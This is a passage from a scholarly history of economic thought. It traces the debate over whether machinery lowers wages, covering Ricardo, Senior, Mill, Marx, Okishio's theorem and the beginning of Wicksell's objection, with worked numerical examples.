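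These events plausibly made the question seem more urgent to him, but Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has found a particular moment when they changed his mind. Seven months after Peterloo he was still telling McCulloch that machines do not lower wages. The chapter does not mention hand-loom weavers or the power loom. It offers another explanation for low wages in those years, which is that peace had put soldiers and sailors out of work.

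The evidence better supports the explanation Samuel Hollander favours, the development of Ricardo's own theory. In the autumn of 1820 Ricardo was writing his notes on Malthus and revising his chapter on value, where he had to consider how fixed and durable capital affects prices. Malthus had quoted Barton's claim that the demand for labour depends on circulating capital, and had accepted it for individual cases but not for a whole nation. Ricardo sided with Barton in his note on this passage. He wrote that a capitalist has no reason to care whether his capital is fixed or circulating, but that the difference is "of the greatest importance" to people who live by wages, because they depend on the gross revenue. In another note he asked whether replacing men with horses would not greatly reduce the demand for labour, even if it increased the produce.

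After this, Ricardo had only to see that a profitable machine could reduce gross revenue. Sraffa calls the notes a transitional stage, which seems right, because other notes from the same months still defend the old view. Judging from the notes, Barton's distinction between the two kinds of capital also seems to have influenced Ricardo, but only when it reached him through Malthus, by which time Ricardo was already thinking about fixed capital.

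John Lewis Mallet, an acquaintance, also left a more personal account. He wrote in his diary in 1823 that he had objected to the prevailing opinion of machinery at a dinner in Ricardo's house three years before. Ricardo disagreed at the time, but later told Mallet that the conversation had led him to reconsider the subject and write the chapter. The date fits well, and a chance objection could have prompted Ricardo to rethink the question without supplying his eventual argument.

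### McCulloch's protest

McCulloch had some reason to feel let down by Ricardo, who had talked him out of Barton's view in 1820. In March 1821 McCulloch told readers of the *Edinburgh Review* that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour. On 25 April Ricardo wrote to him that he would find little new in the third edition, though Ricardo did mention that he had changed his opinion of machinery. The book went on sale the following month.

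After reading the chapter, McCulloch complained of "the extreme erroneousness of the principles" to which Ricardo had "incautiously lent the sanction" of his name. Ricardo answered that these truths seemed to him as demonstrable as any in geometry, and that he was only astonished to have missed them for so long. The comparison is fair for the arithmetic of his example, but how often employers build machines with money that would have gone to wages, instead of with new savings, is an empirical question. Ricardo himself thought such cases were unusual.

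In a letter to McCulloch of 30 June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo considered the extreme case of his argument. If machinery could do all the work that labour does, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labour". The owner in his example would then have £20,000 worth of machines, pay no wages, and need a gross produce of only £2,000, all of it profit. Four years earlier, Ricardo had told Barton that such a case could not really occur.

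## Senior and John Stuart Mill: harm is possible but uncommon

Nassau Senior and John Stuart Mill agreed with Ricardo that a machine could lower wages by using up the capital that paid them. They thought this seldom happened, because employers usually built machines out of new savings or their own profits. This became the standard view in Britain, largely through Mill's textbook. Taussig says in *Wages and Capital* that the textbook dominated economic thought for nearly a generation.

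### Senior's two exceptions

Senior accepted Ricardo's reasoning and denied only its practical importance, though Ishii lists him among Ricardo's opponents. He discussed it in his *Outline* of 1836, which later appeared as *Political Economy*. Senior counted only the goods that workers use as the fund for wages. In his view, destroying half the plate glass in the country would reduce capital but not wages, while destroying half the coarse tobacco would lower real wages at once.

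A machine can therefore lower the general wage only by leaving fewer goods for workers. Senior thought this could happen if building the machine took people away from making workers' goods, or if the machine used up more of those goods than it produced.

The first exception is Ricardo's case, which Senior restated in numbers of men. A capitalist starts each year with wages for 26 men. Twenty of them produce the next year's wages for all 26, and the other six produce goods for the capitalist. One year he has ten of the twenty build a machine, so the remaining ten produce wages for only 13 men. From then on, seven men work and repair the machine, which also produces wages for 13. The capitalist still has six men producing goods for him, but the fund for wages has halved.

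Senior blamed the machine's cost for this, and thought it a vulgar error to blame its productive power. If the machine had produced wages for 30 men, the fund would have grown as soon as it started work. The fund would also have grown if the capitalist had paid for the machine out of his profits, by having five of his own six men build it over two years. The other twenty men would have gone on producing wages for 26. If seven of them then worked the machine and thirteen continued as before, they would produce wages for about 30. The same machine can thus halve the fund or raise it by about 15%, depending on whether the capitalist builds it by cutting his workers' consumption or his own.

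Meacci (2008) argues that the argument in Ricardo's original example would hold even if the new machines were identical to those already in use, as long as no additional saving paid for them.

### Horses and steam engines

Senior's second exception applied only to horses and working cattle. In his example, twenty men on a farm feed themselves and six others who produce goods for the farmer. Five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten.

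| | Men only | Men and five horses |
|---|---|---|
| Men working the land | 20 | 10 |
| Men producing goods for the farmer | 6 | 8 |
| Men's rations eaten by horses | 0 | 8 |
| Men the farm supports | 26 | 18 |

Senior believed that changes of this kind were causing much of the distress in Ireland. He imagined 500 acres on which fifty families grew little more than their own food. If the landlord turned the land into a single farm, ten families with ten horses would grow food for only thirty families, but he would collect much more rent. Landowners had once preferred to have many dependants. Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland chief with no more than £500 a year in rent, took 800 of his tenants into the rebellion of 1745. Once landowners cared more about money, they had a reason to clear tenants off their estates.

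Senior expected better farming to make up the loss "after a short interval". He did not say how long the interval would be, or how the forty families who had lost their land would live in the meantime.

Senior thought steam-powered and other inanimate machinery almost never fell under either exception. It did not eat workers' food, its owners paid for much of it out of profits or rent, and it produced a great deal compared with what it cost. Britain had used at most 1.2 million pounds of cotton wool a year before the spinning jenny, and it used 240 million when Senior wrote. He knew of no case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's total annual produce. But the cotton figures are weak evidence against Ricardo, who was concerned with the total supply of necessaries in the years just after employers build machines. Cotton output could grow two-hundredfold over several decades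 even if that supply fell for a time.

Senior also considered machines that make things workers do not buy. In Birmingham he had seen a small screw that let one man cut as many corkscrews as sixty had cut before. Demand for corkscrews is limited, so some makers had probably lost their jobs. Senior argued that the fund for wages and the number of workers had not changed, so wages must have risen in some other trade by as much as they had fallen in this one.

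As evidence that machinery raised wages, Senior quoted a factory commissioner named Cowell on the spinners of fine yarn in Manchester. In 1829 a spinner earned 4s. 1d. per pound of yarn on a mule that made 312 pounds in a given time. Two years later he earned 2s. 5d. per pound on one that made 648. His earnings for the same time had risen by 23%. But his output had more than doubled, so the trade needed fewer than half as many spinners to make the same amount of yarn, and could keep them all only by selling more than twice as much. Cowell made his optimistic forecast conditional on the cotton trade continuing to grow as it had for thirty years.

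### Mill's restatement of Ricardo

Mill published his *Principles of Political Economy* on 25 April 1848. According to de Marchi's *The success of Mill's Principles*, Mill meant the book to replace the *Wealth of Nations*. In his chapter on circulating and fixed capital, Mill explains more clearly than Ricardo had why a profitable machine can reduce a country's output.

Mill observed that an employer who spends his capital on wages must get all of it back from that year's product, with a profit. An employer who spends it on a machine needs only the profit and enough to cover the year's repairs and wear. In symbols, let C be circulating capital, K fixed capital, r the rate of profit, and d the fraction of the fixed capital that the owner must make good each year. The smallest yearly output that will satisfy the owner is

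(1 + r)C + (r + d)K

If he moves an amount M from wages into a machine, this minimum falls by M(1 − d). In Ricardo's example M is £7,500 and d is zero, so the owner does as well as before with £7,500 less output. If the machine wears out within a year, as McCulloch's did, d is 1 and the minimum does not fall, so the machine puts nobody out of work.

Mill gave the example of a farmer who spends 2,000 quarters of corn a year on wages. Half his men spend a year making a permanent improvement to the land, and afterwards he needs only half as many labourers.

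| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on wages (quarters) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sunk in the improvement | 0 | 1,000 |
| Yearly harvest | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Profit | 400 | 500 |
| Rate of profit | 20% | 25% |

The farmer gains from any harvest above 1,400 quarters, but the country's gross produce falls if the harvest is below 2,400. He therefore profits from producing less whenever the harvest is between these two figures. In Mill's example, the owner also has a lasting motive, which he lacked in Ricardo's.

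Mill used the same reasoning against the compensation theory. He agreed that the cotton industry employed many times more people than it had before the inventions of Hargreaves and Arkwright. But if the capital that employed them had come from other trades, workers as a class had gained nothing from its transfer. Buyers of cheaper cloth had money left over, but he argued that this did not help workers either, because demand for goods is not demand for labour. Other trades could not hire more people without more capital, and displaced workers were buying less.

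Hans Neisser claims, in an article the blog EconoSpeak reprinted in 2014, that the other classical economists did not take up McCulloch's argument because it conflicted with this theory of the demand for labour. He overstates this, since Senior pointed out that buyers of cheaper corkscrews had more to spend on labour.

### Machines built from new savings

Mill nevertheless doubted that improvements often injured the working class as a whole, even temporarily. Like Ricardo, he expected employers to introduce them gradually and pay for them out of each year's new savings. Expensive machinery also required secure property, enterprise and a willingness to wait for a return, and a country with these advantages would also add quickly to its circulating capital. Workers would suffer if fixed capital grew so fast that it slowed the usual growth of the wages fund, but Mill thought fixed capital probably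 did not grow proportionally faster than circulating capital in any country.

He gave no figures for this last claim, and Barton had believed the opposite. Mill also named two recent exceptions in his footnotes: the clearing of small farmers from the north of Scotland, and the conversion of Irish land to cattle after the potato famine. Both come from farming, like Senior's examples from Ireland.

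In Book IV, Mill added a stronger argument that applied to rich countries. Where savings are plentiful and profits low, part of each year's new capital goes abroad or is lost in reckless speculation. If this capital had no such outlets, it would push profits down until people stopped saving. A machine built with it takes nothing from workers, because it "merely draws off at one orifice what was already flowing out at another".

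The earlier equation for the wages fund, saving less spending on machines, needs one more term to include these outlets. If X is the saving that goes abroad or to waste, then

change in the wages fund = S − M − X

Suppose S is £5 million, M (spending on machines) is £1 million and X (the outflow) is £3 million, so the fund grows by £1 million. If spending on machines rises to £3 million and the outflow falls to £1 million, the fund still grows by £1 million. It grows more slowly only when spending on machines exceeds £4 million, because there is then no outflow left to divert.

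Mill's main example was the railway boom of the 1840s, which he thought had absorbed savings that would otherwise have left the country. In a later note he observed that capital was soon overflowing again. The argument is persuasive for Britain at that time, but it doesn't show that Britain had savings to spare when machine spinning began to spread seventy years earlier. Mill himself warned that machinery could be "extremely injurious" for a time in a country where capital grew slowly.

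He also argued that improvements eventually enlarge the wages fund, because they make workers' goods cheaper and raise profits, which people can save. The farmer in his example earns an extra 100 quarters a year, and Mill thought these gains would replace the missing 1,000 "in a few years". It would take ten years if the farmer saved only the extra 100 each year, or about six if he also saved a 20% profit on what he had already saved.

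### What governments should do

Mill thought governments should still protect the people machinery harmed, despite this eventual benefit. If machinery ever absorbed capital fast enough to reduce the wages fund materially, he wanted legislators to slow its introduction. Even when total employment did not fall, particular groups of workers nearly always lost their jobs, and he thought nothing deserved a legislator's care more than their interests.

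Mill did not explain in these chapters how a government should slow investment or whom it should compensate. But he argued that a rich country could borrow large sums for good public purposes, such as education or colonisation, without putting any labourer out of work. By the same reasoning, it could afford to support displaced workers.

Mill was less satisfied than Senior with what machinery had achieved. In his chapter on the stationary state, he wrote that it was questionable whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He thought they had made fortunes for manufacturers and added to the comforts of the middle classes, but had otherwise mainly allowed more people to live the same life of drudgery.

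This was consistent with his belief that machinery eventually increased the demand for labour, because population could grow along with that demand. Machines would shorten the working day only under just institutions and with deliberate limits on population. Mill thought a stationary state might bring this about, since people could then use better methods to work less rather than produce more.

### The 1869 retraction

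Mill's argument about machinery assumed a wages fund, and so did his early views on trade unions. *John Stuart Mill, the Bargaining Theory of Wages and the Trades Unions* (Vint, 2017) describes his 1848 argument that unions could hold general wages above the market rate only by keeping some workers unemployed. By 1862 he regarded unions as necessary to a free labour market, but he still accepted the wages fund.

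Mill gave up the wages-fund doctrine in *Thornton on Labour and Its Claims*, his review of a book by his friend William Thornton, published in the *Fortnightly Review* in May and June 1869. Mill reasoned that if employers must spend a fixed sum on wages, they will hire proportionally more workers when wages fall. But an employer hires only as many people as he needs to make what he expects to sell. A fall in wages doesn't necessarily raise his sales, so he may hire nobody extra and keep the difference.

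A defender of the wages fund could reply that the employer would invest the difference, which would then pay wages elsewhere. Mill answered that no fixed line separates an employer's capital from his income. The employer pays for his household and his workers out of the same means, so he can spend more on either by spending less on the other.

Suppose a farmer starts the year with 1,200 quarters and plans to spend 1,000 on 100 workers and 200 on his family. If the workers bargain their wages up to 11 quarters each, he pays them 1,100 and his family lives on 100. The wages fund is 1,100 quarters only because of that bargain. For Mill, the real limit on wages was the point at which they would ruin the employer or make him give up the business.

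In the second part of the review, Mill set narrower limits for workers as a whole. Wages could not stay so high that capital stopped keeping pace with population, or so low that workers could not maintain their numbers. Between these limits, wages depended on bargaining. Isolated workers would usually get the lowest wage, while a union of all trades might obtain the highest. Stirati (2020) argues that the criticisms Mill accepted revived much of Smith's approach to wages, and that this approach conflicts with the wages-fund theory. Smith had described a contest over wages in which masters could hold out longer than their workmen.

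Historians disagree about how much Mill gave up. Vint calls the review a double recantation, because Mill abandoned both the fixed fund and the belief that unions could do no more than bring wages up to the market rate. In *Mill's Affirmation of the Classical Wage Fund Doctrine*, Donoghue (1997) disputes the general view that Mill abandoned the doctrine unconditionally. Mill plainly denied in the review that the fund was fixed, which supports Vint on that point, but he still held that employers cannot pay out what they do not have and that wages fall when more workers compete for jobs.

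The remaining limit on what employers can pay preserves much of Ricardo's argument. In his £20,000 example, only £7,500 worth of necessaries is available after the year spent building the machine. Even if the men could bargain away the owner's entire profit, these necessaries would support only 375 of the original 650 men. Bargaining could therefore save at most 100 of the 375 lost jobs.

The retraction does more to weaken the reassurances about machinery. Senior's promise that another trade would gain what the corkscrew-makers lost depended on a fixed wages fund. If the fund is not fixed, employers may keep what they save on wages and spend it on themselves. Mill's new account of hiring is also hard to reconcile with his earlier reply to the compensation theory. If employers hire according to what they expect to sell, the demand for goods affects the demand for labour more directly than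 he had allowed in 1848.

Mill did not rework his chapters on machinery to deal with these problems. In the preface to the 1871 edition of *Principles of Political Economy*, he wrote that the results of the new discussion of wages were "not yet ripe for incorporation in a general treatise", and he made only a few corrections to the wording.

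## Marx: machinery, unemployment and the falling share of wages

Marx did not share Mill's confidence that machines built from new savings would rarely harm workers as a class. He argued that as employers keep buying better machinery, they need fewer workers for every pound they invest, and those left without work compete for jobs and hold down everyone's wages. He developed the argument in London, drawing heavily on the census and the reports of government factory inspectors, and published it in 1867 in the first volume of *Capital*.

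### Why employers buy machines

Marx measured the value of a good by the labour-time that society normally needs to produce it, including the labour in its materials. A worker sells his labour-power, or ability to work, and its value is the labour-time needed to produce the goods that he and his family usually consume. He replaces that value in part of the working day and spends the rest producing surplus value, which goes to his employer and is the source of profit, interest and rent.

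In Marx's example in *Capital Volume One*, the working day is twelve hours, an hour's labour is worth sixpence, and a worker makes twelve articles a day, each from sixpence worth of materials. One employer then finds a way to double this to 24. His rivals still charge a shilling, so he can undercut them by selling at tenpence and make more profit than they do. The last column follows from Marx's assumption that competition eventually brings the price down to ninepence, the value of the labour and materials in each article.

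| Per worker per day | Old method | Innovator | After rivals copy him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Price of each | 12d. | 10d. | 9d. |
| Sales | 12s. | 20s. | 18s. |
| Materials | 6s. | 12s. | 12s. |
| Wage | 5s. | 5s. | 5s. |
| Surplus value | 1s. | 3s. | 1s. |

The innovator's extra two shillings last only until his rivals adopt his method, which they have to do because the old one costs them elevenpence per article in materials and wages.

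If workers buy the article, employers in every trade gain lastingly, because it takes less labour to produce what the worker lives on. In Marx's figures, the value of a day's labour-power falls from five shillings to three, so the worker replaces his wage in six hours instead of ten, and the surplus rises from one shilling to three. Marx called this relative surplus value, to distinguish it from the absolute surplus value that employers gain by lengthening the day. An employer can contribute to it without intending to, as when a shirt-maker cheapens shirts only to outsell other shirt-makers.

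A ten-hour day makes the effect on the labour share easy to see. Suppose that six hours produce what the worker consumes and four produce surplus value, so his share of the value he adds is 60%. If output per hour then doubles in every trade that supplies him, the same goods take three hours. He lives exactly as before, but his share is 30%. More generally,

new labour share = old labour share × (real wage growth factor ÷ productivity growth factor)

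If the worker gets 50% more goods, his share still falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45% (60% × 1.5 ÷ 2). Ricardo had reasoned in much the same way about the division of hats, coats and corn. But he thought the rising cost of food would keep pushing labour's share back up, whereas Marx expected better methods to keep reducing it.

### The carpet factory

The compensation theorists argued that a machine frees enough capital to re-employ the people it displaces. In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, Marx replied with the example of a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 men at £30 a year each, then discharges 50 of them and spends their wages on machinery.

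| | Before | With a £1,500 machine | With a £1,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Machinery | 0 | £1,500 | £1,000 |
| Wages | £3,000 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Men employed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Capital set free | – | 0 | £500 |

The £1,500 machine takes all the capital that used to pay the 50 men, so the manufacturer has no money left to hire anybody. Even the cheaper machine frees only £500, enough to pay about 16 of them, and fewer in practice because new workers need materials and equipment too. If the £500 went into a business with the same proportions as the mechanised factory, only £136 of it would pay wages, enough for four or five men.

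Marx then considered the food and clothing, worth £1,500, that the 50 men used to buy. Economists said that these goods were still there and would support the men in new jobs. Marx answered that the goods had never been capital in relation to the carpet-makers, who had bought them as customers and could no longer do so without wages. Unless someone else bought the goods, prices would fall and the people who made them would start to lose their jobs as well.

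The example is sound for the year in which the manufacturer buys the machine, but it leaves out what he saves afterwards. If the machine lasts ten years, he needs to set aside £150 a year to replace it, and he no longer pays £1,500 a year in wages. At the old price of carpets he is £1,350 a year better off, and once competition lowers the price, his customers have that money instead. Either he or they could invest it and create jobs.

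Marx answered in *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation* that new capital would have hired people anyway. If it is about to create 60 jobs when machines displace 50 men, the demand for labour grows by only ten, whether the new jobs go to those men or to others. This reply works for new capital that comes from savings people would have made without the machine, but not for capital from savings that the machine made possible.

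Marx also doubted that the displaced workers would get the new jobs. Years of one narrow task had left them worth little in any other trade, and young people entering the labour market every year filled most of the vacancies. Meanwhile, he wrote, most of the original victims "starve and perish".

### The jobs that machinery created

Marx accepted that machinery could increase employment in other industries. If power looms make 400,000 yards of cloth where hand looms made 100,000, they need four times as much cotton, which workers must grow and transport. Machine spinning had drawn people into hand weaving until there were 800,000 weavers, whom the power loom then ruined. Machinery had also created new industries, though Marx thought them small. The census of 1861 counted 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways in England and Wales.

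Domestic service employed far more people, 1,208,648, almost exactly as many as the textile factories and mines combined (1,208,442). Marx took the large number of servants as a sign that the rich were consuming much of what machinery added to output.

He also described how a mechanised trade can end up employing more people than before. The figures are for a business that pays each man £1 a week.

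| | Weekly capital | Part spent on wages | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machinery | £500 | three-fifths | 300 |
| After machinery | £500 | one-fifth | 100 |
| After expansion | £1,500 | one-fifth | 300 |
| After further expansion | £2,000 | one-fifth | 400 |

Employment has risen by a third, but capital had to grow fourfold for this to happen. Under the old method, £2,000 a week would have employed 1,200 men.

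### The organic composition of capital

Marx called spending on machines and materials constant capital and spending on wages variable capital. The organic composition of capital is the ratio of constant to variable capital, insofar as changes in that ratio reflect changes in technique. In the table, the ratio rises from two-thirds to four.

Marx estimated that capital in spinning was half constant and half variable at the beginning of the eighteenth century, and seven-eighths constant in his day. The organic composition, the ratio of constant to variable capital, had therefore risen from 1 to 7. The amount of cotton and machinery that a given quantity of labour used up had grown many hundredfold, but their value had grown much less because cotton and machines had become cheaper.

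If K is the total capital, q its organic composition and w the wage, the number of jobs is

N = K / [w(1 + q)]

At a constant wage, employment grows only if K grows by a larger factor than 1 + q does. Marx imagined a capital that triples from £6,000 to £18,000 while q rises from 1 to 4. Spending on wages then rises only 20%, from £3,000 to £3,600.

The equation does not determine which of the two will grow faster, and neither did Marx's reasoning. He expected the organic composition to rise at an accelerating rate, because large firms were absorbing small ones and owners replaced worn-out machines with better ones. These are reasons for q to rise, but they also help capital to grow. The census figures that Marx cites for England and Wales point both ways:

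| People employed | 1851 | 1861 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 2,011,447 | 1,924,110 | −4% |
| Worsted manufacture | 102,714 | 79,242 | −23% |
| Silk weaving | 111,940 | 101,678 | −9% |
| Cotton spinning and weaving | 371,777 | 456,646 | +23% |
| Coal mining | 183,389 | 246,613 | +34% |

Employment in cotton, the best-known machine industry, grew about twice as fast as the population. Marx's example of a factory district in the north of England is also ambiguous. Between 1860 and 1865, its 652 factories increased their number of power looms by 11% and employed 5½% fewer people, but Marx reported in a footnote that another 110 mills were ready to take on workers.

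### What Marx credited to Barton and Ricardo

Marx thought that several economists had guessed at this law without understanding it, and that Barton had contributed the most. But Barton divided capital into fixed and circulating, while Marx thought the division that mattered was between capital spent on wages and capital spent on everything else. Raw cotton, for example, is circulating capital, but buying more of it employs no more spinners than buying a machine does.

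Marx thought Ricardo had made an important advance on Barton by seeing that machinery could make existing workers redundant. Ricardo had also shown, in his chapter on value, why machine-makers cannot employ everyone their machines replace. If a £5,000 machine does the work of 100 men paid £50 a year each, and its maker earns £750 in profit, the maker can have employed at most 85 men to build it. Marx praised Ricardo's "scientific impartiality and love of truth" in abandoning the compensation theory.

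Marx objected to Ricardo's reliance on gross produce, and also thought that Ricardo had overlooked the independent producer. A hand-loom weaver who owned his loom lost his capital along with his work, since nobody would pay for what the loom could make. Marx wrote that it was ridiculous to say that such a man's old capital still created the same demand for labour.

### The reserve army

Marx called the unemployed and half-employed the industrial reserve army. He included factory boys whom employers discharged when they grew up, farm labourers ready to leave for the towns, and people with irregular, badly paid work at home. Below them were the paupers, who lived on public relief.

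Employers need this reserve because trade does not grow steadily. Marx described a cycle of about ten years, in which moderate activity gives way to a boom, a crisis and stagnation. In a boom, employers suddenly want thousands of extra workers for a new railway or export market, and the reserve supplies them without taking anyone from other trades. Herman Merivale, an Oxford economist whom Marx quotes, had already argued in 1841 that if several hundred thousand surplus workers emigrated during a crisis, manufacturers would run short of workers at the next revival, and replacing the emigrants would take a generation.

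In Marx's theory, wages depend on the size of the reserve of unemployed workers. As a boom absorbs the unemployed, workers can demand higher wages. Wages may keep rising if employers still find it profitable to expand. Otherwise investment slows, employers discharge workers, and wages fall again, though not necessarily to where they started. High wages also encourage employers to mechanise. Between 1849 and 1859, wars, railways and factories drew labourers away from English farms, and weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings. The farmers brought in more machinery, and labourers were soon plentiful again.

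Employed workers add to the reserve when they work longer hours. In 1863 cotton spinners in Blackburn complained that one mill was asking men to work twelve or thirteen hours a day while hundreds stood idle who would gladly have worked part of the time. The idle men also made it hard for the others to refuse. Marx thought trade unions could weaken this pressure by organising employed and unemployed workers together.

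Marx thus attributed unemployment to investment, not to births as Malthus had. He objected that population responds to wages too slowly to explain a ten-year cycle. Malthus himself had written that new workers take sixteen or eighteen years to reach the market, and by then the boom that raised wages is long over. Marx also did not think workers could raise their wages for long by having fewer children, because scarcer labour would give employers another reason to buy machines.

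The argument about timing is convincing for the business cycle but less so over several generations, when population growth affects how many people need work. Even so, birth rates alone were a poor explanation for British poverty, since annual population growth in England and Wales had slowed from 1.5% in the 1810s to 1.1% in the 1850s.

Marx also claimed that the reserve army grows as society gets richer, but his evidence does not establish this. He cited official figures of 877,767 paupers in England and Wales in 1856 and 971,433 in 1865, with a peak of over a million during the cotton shortage caused by the American Civil War. The number rose 11% from 1856 to 1865, about as much as the population. Marx considered the count increasingly misleading because many of the poor would rather go hungry than enter a workhouse. If so, the count cannot be used to show that the reserve army was growing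 either.

### Control in the factory

Marx began his chapter on machinery with Mill's doubt that any invention had lightened a day's toil. He answered that employers bought machines to shorten the part of the day in which the worker earns his wage, never to lighten his toil. Because an idle machine earns nothing, they also had a reason to lengthen the whole day.

A craftsman in a workshop uses his tools at his own pace, but a factory worker has to keep up with the engine. Overlookers enforce attendance with written rules and fines. The craftsman's skill now belongs to the engineers who design the machine, and the person who minds the machine is easier to replace. Marx compared Smith's pin workshop with a needle factory. Smith's ten men made 48,000 pins a day between them, while one woman or girl in the factory could supervise four machines that made nearly 600,000 needles a day.

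Employers sometimes bought machines specifically to defeat their workers. Marx noted that strikes in the engineer William Fairbairn's own workshops had led him to find several important uses for machinery in machine-building. Marx therefore thought machinery weakened workers even when they kept their jobs. Smith had blamed dull work on the division of labour, but Marx blamed the employer's control of the machine. He distinguished the machine itself, which could shorten and lighten work, from the use capitalists made of it.

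He took this distinction furthest in the *Grundrisse*, his unpublished notebooks from 1857–58. In a passage now known as the Fragment on Machines, he imagined production that depends mainly on science and technology, with workers watching and regulating the process. Labour-time would then be a poor measure of wealth, although capitalists would still depend on it for their profits. He thought this contradiction would help to bring capitalism down, and that people could then use machinery to gain free time. The passage is speculative, and *Capital* puts much more weight on machinery's effects on factory workers at the time.

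### The falling rate of profit

Like Smith and Ricardo, Marx thought that the rate of profit tends to fall. In his theory, surplus value comes only from living labour, so profits shrink relative to capital as employers spend more of it on machines and materials. If e is surplus value divided by wages, which Marx called the rate of surplus value, the rate of profit is

r = e / (1 + q)

In an example in the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's manuscripts in 1894, wages and surplus value are £100 each throughout, so the labour share stays at 50%.

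| Constant capital | Organic composition | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 0.5 | 67% |
| £100 | 1 | 50% |
| £200 | 2 | 33% |
| £300 | 3 | 25% |
| £400 | 4 | 20% |

This is a fall in the whole surplus relative to capital, not just in one part of it. Marx argued in *Economic Manuscripts*, a draft from the early 1860s, that even rent was falling in proportion to the capital invested in farming.

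But mechanisation should also raise e, as Marx had explained in his account of relative surplus value. To keep the rate of profit at 50% when the organic composition reaches 4, e has to rise from 100% to 250%, which implies a labour share of 29%. Marx recognised this and replied that a rising e can sustain the rate of profit only up to a limit. If 24 workers each provide two hours of surplus labour a day, they provide 48 hours in total. Two workers could not provide that much in a twelve-hour day even if they were paid nothing. But this limit matters only if constant capital keeps growing relative to hours worked, and cheaper machines and materials hold back its growth in value. Marx listed this cheapening among several influences that could slow or interrupt the fall in the rate of profit.

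### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a result that contradicts Marx's law under certain conditions. He assumed that capitalists adopt a new technique only if it lowers their costs at current prices and wages, and that the real wage stays the same. Under these assumptions, the general rate of profit cannot be lower than before once competition has equalised profits across industries again. It is higher if the technique improves the production of goods that workers buy, or of anything used directly or indirectly to make them.

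The reason is clearest in an economy with a single product. The invented figures below show how 100 quarters of corn divide between seed and other materials, wages and profit. The new method uses 50 per cent more materials but only a quarter of the labour.

| | Old method | New method, same real wage | New method, same labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wages | 40 | 10 | 27 |
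| Profit | 20 | 30 | 13 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 43% | 15% |
| Wages as a share of wages and profit | 67% | 25% | 67% |

At the old wage, the new method costs 70 quarters instead of 80, so farmers adopt it. The lower cost must also raise their rate of profit, even though the organic composition has risen from 1 to 6. The rate falls below 25% only if the real wage more than doubles. In the last column, the real wage has risen to about 2.7 times its old level, in line with output per worker, and the rate of profit falls as Marx predicted.

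Marx and Okishio therefore reach different results largely because they hold different things constant. Marx's table holds the labour share constant, which implies that real wages rise in proportion to productivity, while Okishio's theorem holds the real wage constant, so the labour share falls as productivity rises. Under Okishio's assumptions, the rate of profit can fall, as Marx predicted, only if workers gain something from better methods.

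Many Marxists accept the proof but dispute its assumptions. Anwar Shaikh argued in 1978 that firms compete by cutting unit costs even when this requires so much machinery that they earn less on their capital. Suppose the old method makes £100 worth of goods for £80 on a capital of £100, and a new one makes them for £70 on a capital of £200. The rate of profit falls from 20% to 15%, but a firm with the new method can cut its price below £80 and ruin rivals who keep the old one. This explains why rivals would have to follow, but it explains less well why the first firm would accept a lower return when it could have put its money elsewhere.

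Andrew Kliman and other Marxists object that Okishio values machines and materials at the new, lower prices, although their owners paid the old ones. The rate of profit can fall when measured against what owners actually spent. This fairly describes firms that have just bought machines which then become cheaper. But the fall in profit depends on prices continuing to fall, and the effect fades if they settle. Okishio later questioned whether competition would ever bring the economy to the equilibrium his proof assumes.

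### Did wages have to stay low?

In 1848 Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that the modern worker sinks deeper into poverty as industry advances. If Marx still meant this in 1867, he was wrong about Britain, where real wages rose by well over 50 percent between 1850 and 1900. In terms of his equation, capital grew fast enough to outweigh its rising organic composition. Emigration also reduced the number of people competing for work, and trade unions grew stronger.

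Marx doubted the early part of this rise. In 1863 William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the rich had been growing richer and the poor less poor. Marx replied that the accounts of a London orphanage showed the price of necessities rising by 20% between 1851–53 and 1860–62. One institution's accounts are weak evidence about the whole country, and food had been unusually cheap in the early 1850s.

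*Capital* makes better sense as a prediction about relative wages. In it, Marx allowed that accumulation could raise wages and let workers buy more clothes and furniture and save a little. Replying to Gladstone, he also wrote that if workers had become less poor only in proportion as the rich grew richer, they were "relatively just as poor". Strictly, that describes a constant labour share, while his theory of relative surplus value points to a falling one. Estimates for Britain from the 1850s to 1914 show the share fluctuating without a lasting fall, so the relative reading fits the later nineteenth century poorly, though better than the absolute one.

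In his most famous statement on the subject, Marx wrote that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot must grow worse, "be his payment high or low". He meant insecurity, exhausting work and subjection to the employer as well as pay. Higher wages alone cannot refute this, but the evidence on working hours, at least, is against him. Parliament had limited the hours of women and children in textile factories before he published *Capital*, and many engineering workers won a nine-hour day in the early 1870s.

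## Is Ricardo's argument sound? Wicksell, Hicks and Samuelson

Ricardo compared his reasoning about machinery to geometry, but his arithmetic leaves out what happens if the men an employer discharges then offer to work for less. Later economists worked this out and disagreed about whether a profitable machine can reduce a country's total output, but nearly all of them accepted that it can leave workers worse off.

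### Wicksell's objection

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (1851–1926) answered Ricardo in 1901 with a theory of wages that Ricardo did not have. In this theory, competition makes the wage equal to labour's marginal product, the output an employer would lose with one fewer worker. Boianovsky and Hagemann (2005), in *Wicksell on Technical Change, Real Wages and Employment*, credit him as the first to apply this theory to the effects of technical change on the division of income.

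Wicksell thought a fall in total output was hardly conceivable under free competition. If output fell, some land and workers would be idle or badly used, and somebody could profit by using them better. He imagined ten equal estates, each employing 100 workers to grow crops worth 100,000 shillings a year. The wage is 500 shillings, so each owner keeps 50,000. New machinery then makes grazing more profitable. An estate that switches needs only 50 workers and produces 77,500 shillings' worth, but its owner keeps 52,500.

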